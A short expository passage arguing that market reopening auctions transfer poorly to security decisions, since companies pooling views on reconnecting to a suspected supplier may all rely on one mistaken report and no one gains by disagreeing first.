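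Reopening auctions are the market safeguard that carries over least well to security agents. They work because buyers and sellers show what they think a share is worth through their orders, and a single price can satisfy many of them. Companies deciding whether to reconnect to a suspected supplier could pool their opinions in the same way, but those opinions may all come from one mistaken report, and no company would earn anything by being the first to disagree.
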